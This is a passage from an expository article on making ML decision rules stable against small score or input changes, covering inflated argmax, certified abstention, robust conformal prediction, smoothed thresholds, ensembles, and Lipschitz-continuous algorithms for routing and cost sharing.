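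Their results also depended on what counts as a consistent answer. Soloff and colleagues count going from {cat, dog} to {cat} as no change. A stricter measure divides the number of shared labels by the number of distinct labels across the two answers, so the same pair is half consistent. The inflated argmax helped much less by that measure.

*Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (Liang, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to shortlists and full rankings. To choose the top k candidates, the rule keeps the first k − 1 and applies the inflated argmax to the rest, so the shortlist can have more than k names. In a vote between two candidates, removing one of n voters moves the list of vote shares by at most √2/n, so an ε just above that gives complete stability against losing a voter. With that ε, the rule still declares a single winner whenever the lead is two votes or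 more.

### Does this help against adversarial examples?

Compatibility applies to any two lists of scores, whatever made them differ, so the inflated argmax also tolerates small changes caused by the input or the hardware. In the earlier rounding example, "know" led "have" by about 6 points in one run, and the two words were almost tied in the other. Both gaps are below 7.1 points, so with ε = 0.1 the rule would return both words each time. That would help someone checking the model's confidence, but a chatbot still has to write one word.

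Adversarial examples often move the scores much further. An attack that takes a classifier from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) moves them by √(0.8² + 0.8²) = 1.13. With ε above 1.13, the rule returns both labels at any gap up to 0.8, even when one label has a probability of 0.9. To withstand an attack that moves the scores from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the rule would have to return both labels every time.

If an attacker can turn a confident "cat" into a confident "dog", any decision rule must either change its answer with the scores, which makes it unstable, or ignore at least one confident score. Goodfellow and colleagues found that fooled networks are often very confident in their wrong answers, so the problem isn't confined to extreme cases.

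A stable rule forces the attacker to use a slightly larger perturbation. The smallest adversarial perturbations stop just past the point where two scores tie, where the inflated argmax returns both labels. To get the wrong label alone, the attacker has to continue until that label leads by 0.071. If the gap between the scores starts at 0.8 and shrinks steadily as the perturbation grows, the perturbation needs to be about 9% longer than one that only reaches the tie.

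The rule guarantees stability against changes to the input if the model's sensitivity is also bounded. Suppose the list of scores has an L2 Lipschitz constant of 4. Then for any perturbation shorter than 0.1 ÷ 4 = 0.025, the outputs before and after share at least one label, at every input, even on the decision boundary. With the bound of about 790,000 for AlexNet, the same calculation covers only perturbations shorter than about 0.0000001. The instability of models is therefore a good reason to want a stable rule near ties, but the rule can't be expected to make up for a fragile model.

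### Declining to answer

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, build abstention into a network whose Lipschitz constants they keep small. In this method, ε is the perturbation budget again, and K_i is a Lipschitz constant for the score of label i. Before the network answers "cat", it computes a score for abstaining:

highest value, over all rivals i, of score_i + (K_i + K_cat) · ε.

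The score for abstaining is the strongest rival's score plus the budget times the sum of the two constants. If it exceeds the score for "cat", the answer is in doubt and the network abstains. Suppose "cat" scores 3.1, its strongest rival "dog" scores 1.9, and both constants are 2. With a budget of 0.2, the score for abstaining is 1.9 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.7, so the network answers "cat". With a budget of 0.35, it is 3.3, so the network abstains.

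Whenever this network outputs a label, no perturbation within the budget can change the original network's label. It also never gives different labels to two inputs within 2ε of each other, although it may abstain on one of them. The inputs on which it abstains therefore fill a band between the classes, which lets the rule avoid the connectedness limit.

The drawback is the number of cases these rules leave undecided. On MNIST digits with an L2 budget of 1.58, the network gave a correct answer with a guarantee on 63% of the images, several percentage points more than earlier methods. On the rest, it was wrong or abstained.

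A tiny change to the input can still change the output from "cat" to no answer. Leino and colleagues count that as consistent, which is reasonable if abstaining means that a person takes a quick look. But if it means that an applicant waits six months, the rule has only moved the threshold at which a tiny change has a large effect.

Abstaining without a bound on the model guarantees less. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows how to set a confidence threshold that limits errors to a chosen share of accepted answers, but new cases must resemble past ones, so the guarantee doesn't cover attacks. The method in *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) answers only if the input's internal features are close to those of a training example. Its proof does cover attacks, but assumes the attacker can change those features only along random directions. Requiring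 a closer match makes the method safer but also makes it abstain more often.

Researchers once hoped that detecting an adversarial example would be much easier than classifying it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a proof that dampens this hope. Suppose a detector labels an image x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the right label or rejects the input. This detector can serve as a classifier that never rejects and is right within ε/2:

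1. Run the detector on the altered image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all inputs within ε/2 of the altered image for one that the detector accepts, and use the label it gives there.

The search always succeeds, because the original x is within ε/2 of the perturbed input and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so its label must be correct. Tramèr also proves the converse, so abstaining can double the radius but not increase it further.

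This gives a way to check published claims about detectors. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would be as remarkable as an ordinary classifier with 90% at 4/255. The best classifier at the time had about 79%. By this standard, 12 of 14 published detectors claimed results far beyond the best classifiers, and later attacks completely broke many of these detectors.

The search in the second step is far too slow to run on a real network, so detection could still be easier in practice. Tramèr answers that robustness seemed to be limited by a shortage of data rather than computation. Larger training runs have since improved robustness, which weakens that answer somewhat, but the poor record of detectors supports the conclusion.

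### Prediction sets that allow for an attack

The inflated argmax guarantees only that two answers will overlap, while conformal prediction guarantees a minimum probability that its answer contains the right label. Conformal prediction uses held-out examples with known labels and scores each one by how badly the right label fits, such as 1 minus the probability the model gives that label. For a 90% guarantee with 999 held-out examples, the cutoff q is the 900th smallest score. For a new input, the method returns every label whose score is at most q. This set contains the right label with a probability of at least 90%, on average over inputs, if new inputs come from the same source as the held-out ones.

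An attacked input breaks that condition. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Gendler and colleagues showed in 2022 that small perturbations can make ordinary conformal sets miss the right label too often.

Robust versions make the set larger. For each label, they compute the lowest score it could have at any input within the perturbation budget, and include the label if that score is at most q. Suppose q is 0.85, so the ordinary set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15, and an attacker can change any probability by at most 0.10. The robust set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.05. If the probabilities are 0.80, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02, the set grows from one label to three.

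In return, the 90% guarantee holds under attack. If the ordinary set for the clean image contains the right label, so does the robust set for every image within the budget. The robust sets therefore all share that label. This is the kind of stability the inflated argmax gives, but for changes to the input.

The method needs a reliable value for the 0.10, which randomized smoothing and verification programs can both provide, but slowly. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, use networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the bound takes almost no extra computation, even for ImageNet. The resulting prediction sets were also smaller than those from earlier methods. This approach depends on being able to train a good enough network under that constraint.

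*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reduces smoothing to a single noisy copy of each input. But its guarantee holds on average over the noise, and an adversary can break it if the noise is fixed.

A valid prediction set can still be too large to be useful. A set of forty diagnoses, for example, may well contain the right one, but it doesn't help a doctor choose a treatment. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes attacks designed to make the set as large as possible.

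### Choosing at random, or by degrees

A rule that can't abstain can still have stable probabilities if it chooses at random. Suppose an applicant's chance of approval equals their score. A fall in the score from 0.501 to 0.499 then lowers the chance by 0.2 percentage points. But two separate draws at a score near 0.5 disagree about half the time, so a threshold is better for anyone who wants repeatable decisions.

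The remedy is to draw a random number u between 0 and 1 for each applicant, keep it, and approve the application if the score is above u. The fall from 0.501 to 0.499 reverses the decision only if u lies between the two scores, a 1 in 500 chance. Kumabe and Yoshida (2023), in *Lipschitz Continuous Algorithms for Graph Problems*, call this shared randomness. The rule protects against manipulation only while u is secret, because an applicant who knows u faces an ordinary threshold.

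Choosing or paying in proportion to the score everywhere is expensive, and cost the lender in the previous section a third of its profit. But a rule can change gradually where the decision is close and stay constant elsewhere. The lender could refuse applicants who score below 0.45, lend in full to those above 0.55, and raise the share of the loan (or the chance of getting it) from 0 to 1 at a constant rate in between. The rule's Lipschitz constant is then 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10.

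If the scores are accurate and evenly spread from 0 to 1, a rule of this kind with constant L earns 1/(12L²) less per applicant than the threshold, which earns 0.25.

| Lipschitz constant of the rule | Width of the gradual part | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.3% |

The price falls so fast because the rule differs from the threshold only where a loan would gain or lose the lender almost nothing. With a constant of 10, a change of 0.002 in the score changes the loan by at most 2%. The lender gives up a third of a percent of its profit and no longer reverses whole decisions because of rounding errors. This is a strong case for smoothing a threshold when partial or random outcomes are acceptable and the errors are small. However, a change of 0.1 in the score can still take an applicant from a full loan to none.

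### Medians and votes

Taking the median score from several models can also protect a decision. If no model's score moves by more than 0.01, the median doesn't either. And if an attacker controls fewer than half of the scores, the median stays within the range of the scores the attacker doesn't control. Suppose five models score an application at 0.62, 0.64, 0.65, 0.66 and 0.70, and an attacker pushes the two highest scores to zero. The median falls only from 0.65 to 0.62, while the mean falls from 0.65 to 0.38, below a threshold of 0.5.

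The second guarantee assumes that the attacker can't fool half of the models at once. If a perturbation had an independent 30% chance of fooling each of five models, it would fool a majority 16% of the time. If the models shared all their weaknesses, the figure would stay at 30%, and the organisation would gain nothing from paying for four extra models. Adversarial examples often transfer, even to whole ensembles, so models trained on the same task are likely to share many weaknesses.

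Combining models can also create an instability that none of them has alone. Kedziora (2024), in *Prediction Instability in Machine Learning Ensembles*, proves this by adapting Arrow's theorem, a famous result about voting. Suppose there are three or more labels and each model is flexible enough to rank them in any order. Then any way of combining the models, other than always following one of them, must do at least one of these things for some scores:

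- It ignores a preference that all the models share.
- It reverses its choice between two labels although no model has reversed its ranking of them.
- It changes its choice among the remaining labels when someone removes a label, or adds one that it wouldn't choose.

Averaging scores can change the winning class even when no model changes its ranking of the classes. In Kedziora's example, three decision trees each give class 1 a score of 0.40 on two inputs. On the first input, they give class 2 scores of 0.34, 0.35 and 0.50, which average 0.397, so class 1 wins. On the second, the first tree's score for class 2 is 0.36 instead of 0.34. Every tree still ranks the classes the same way, but the average is now 0.403, so class 2 wins.

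Kedziora's theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. The inflated argmax with ε = 0.1 would handle this one by returning classes 1 and 2 for both inputs, but it has the third problem. If candidates A, B and C score 0.39, 0.33 and 0.28, it returns A and B. If A then withdraws, it returns B and C, so C joins the shortlist even though neither remaining score has changed.

With only two labels, a majority vote among an odd number of models avoids all three problems. Averaging also avoids them once every model has enough data to rank the labels correctly, but by then there is little reason to use more than one model.

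### Routes, pairings and shares of money

Many decisions are more complicated than picking a label. A delivery company feeds predicted travel times into a program that returns a route, and a small change in one prediction can replace the whole route. Kumabe and Yoshida measure this sensitivity by dividing the total length of the road sections that differ between the two routes by the total change in the predictions. They prove that no deterministic program can keep this ratio bounded if it also guarantees a route no longer than some fixed multiple of the shortest. This follows from the connectedness limit again, since the program has to switch routes somewhere between predictions that make route 1 shorter and predictions that make route 2 shorter.

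Random choice can keep the ratio of output change to input change bounded. Suppose a program chooses between two separate routes of about 10 km each. It could always take the shorter one when they differ by 1 km or more, and otherwise choose at random, with the probability shifting linearly from one route to the other as the difference changes. If roadworks add 0.1 km to one route, the probability changes by at most 5 percentage points. Switching routes changes about 20 km of road (10 km removed and 10 km added), so the expected change is at most about 1 km, or ten times the change in the input. The drawback is that the company sometimes drives up to 10% further than necessary. If it accepted at most 5% extra distance, the ratio would double to 20.

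Kumabe and Yoshida found algorithms with similar trade-offs for three general problems. Here n is the number of points in the network, and s is a small number that the user chooses.

| Problem | Guaranteed quality | Lipschitz constant grows like |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest network that connects all points | At most 1 + s times the lowest cost | 1/s |
| Shortest route | At most 1 + s times the shortest | (log n)³/s |
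| Most valuable way to form pairs | At least 1/8 − s of the best value | 1/s |

They also prove that 1/s is the best possible for the first problem and close to the best possible for the second. The third guarantee is weak because it ensures only an eighth of the value of the best pairings, which a company is unlikely to accept, although the algorithm may do better in practice. *Courcelle's Theorem for Lipschitz Continuity* (2025) lists later algorithms for other problems, such as choosing the collection of sets with the lowest total weight that covers everything.

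Money can be divided, so a rule for sharing it can be stable without randomness. In *Lipschitz Continuous Allocations for Optimization Games*, Kumabe and Yoshida (2024) consider a tennis club whose members form pairs and share the prize money they expect to win. The core, a standard idea of fairness, requires that every group of members gets at least as much as it could win by itself.

The core can be very unstable. Suppose 101 players stand in a line, only neighbours can pair up, and each pair is predicted to win a prize of 1. The only allocation in the core gives 1 to each even-numbered player and nothing to the others. If the predicted prizes for the two end pairs drop to zero, the only allocation in the core gives 1 to each odd-numbered player except the two at the ends, and nothing to the others. A total change of 2 in the predicted prizes therefore changes the payments by a total of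 99.

Kumabe and Yoshida's stable rule guarantees each group slightly less than half of what it could win alone. If the rule doesn't have to be stable, the best possible guarantee for such games is two thirds. A member of the club might well accept the lower guarantee to avoid losing everything because of an error in someone else's forecast.

Stability requires a larger compromise when sharing the cost of a power grid. There is always an allocation in the core, where no group pays more than it would for a grid of its own, but under Kumabe and Yoshida's stable rule a group may pay up to four times that amount. The Shapley value, which charges each member the average cost of adding them across all possible joining orders, is also stable here, with a Lipschitz constant of 2, but computing it exactly is impractical for large grids. The same rule can be less stable for other problems, such as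 the tennis club, where its Lipschitz constant can grow with the logarithm of the number of players.
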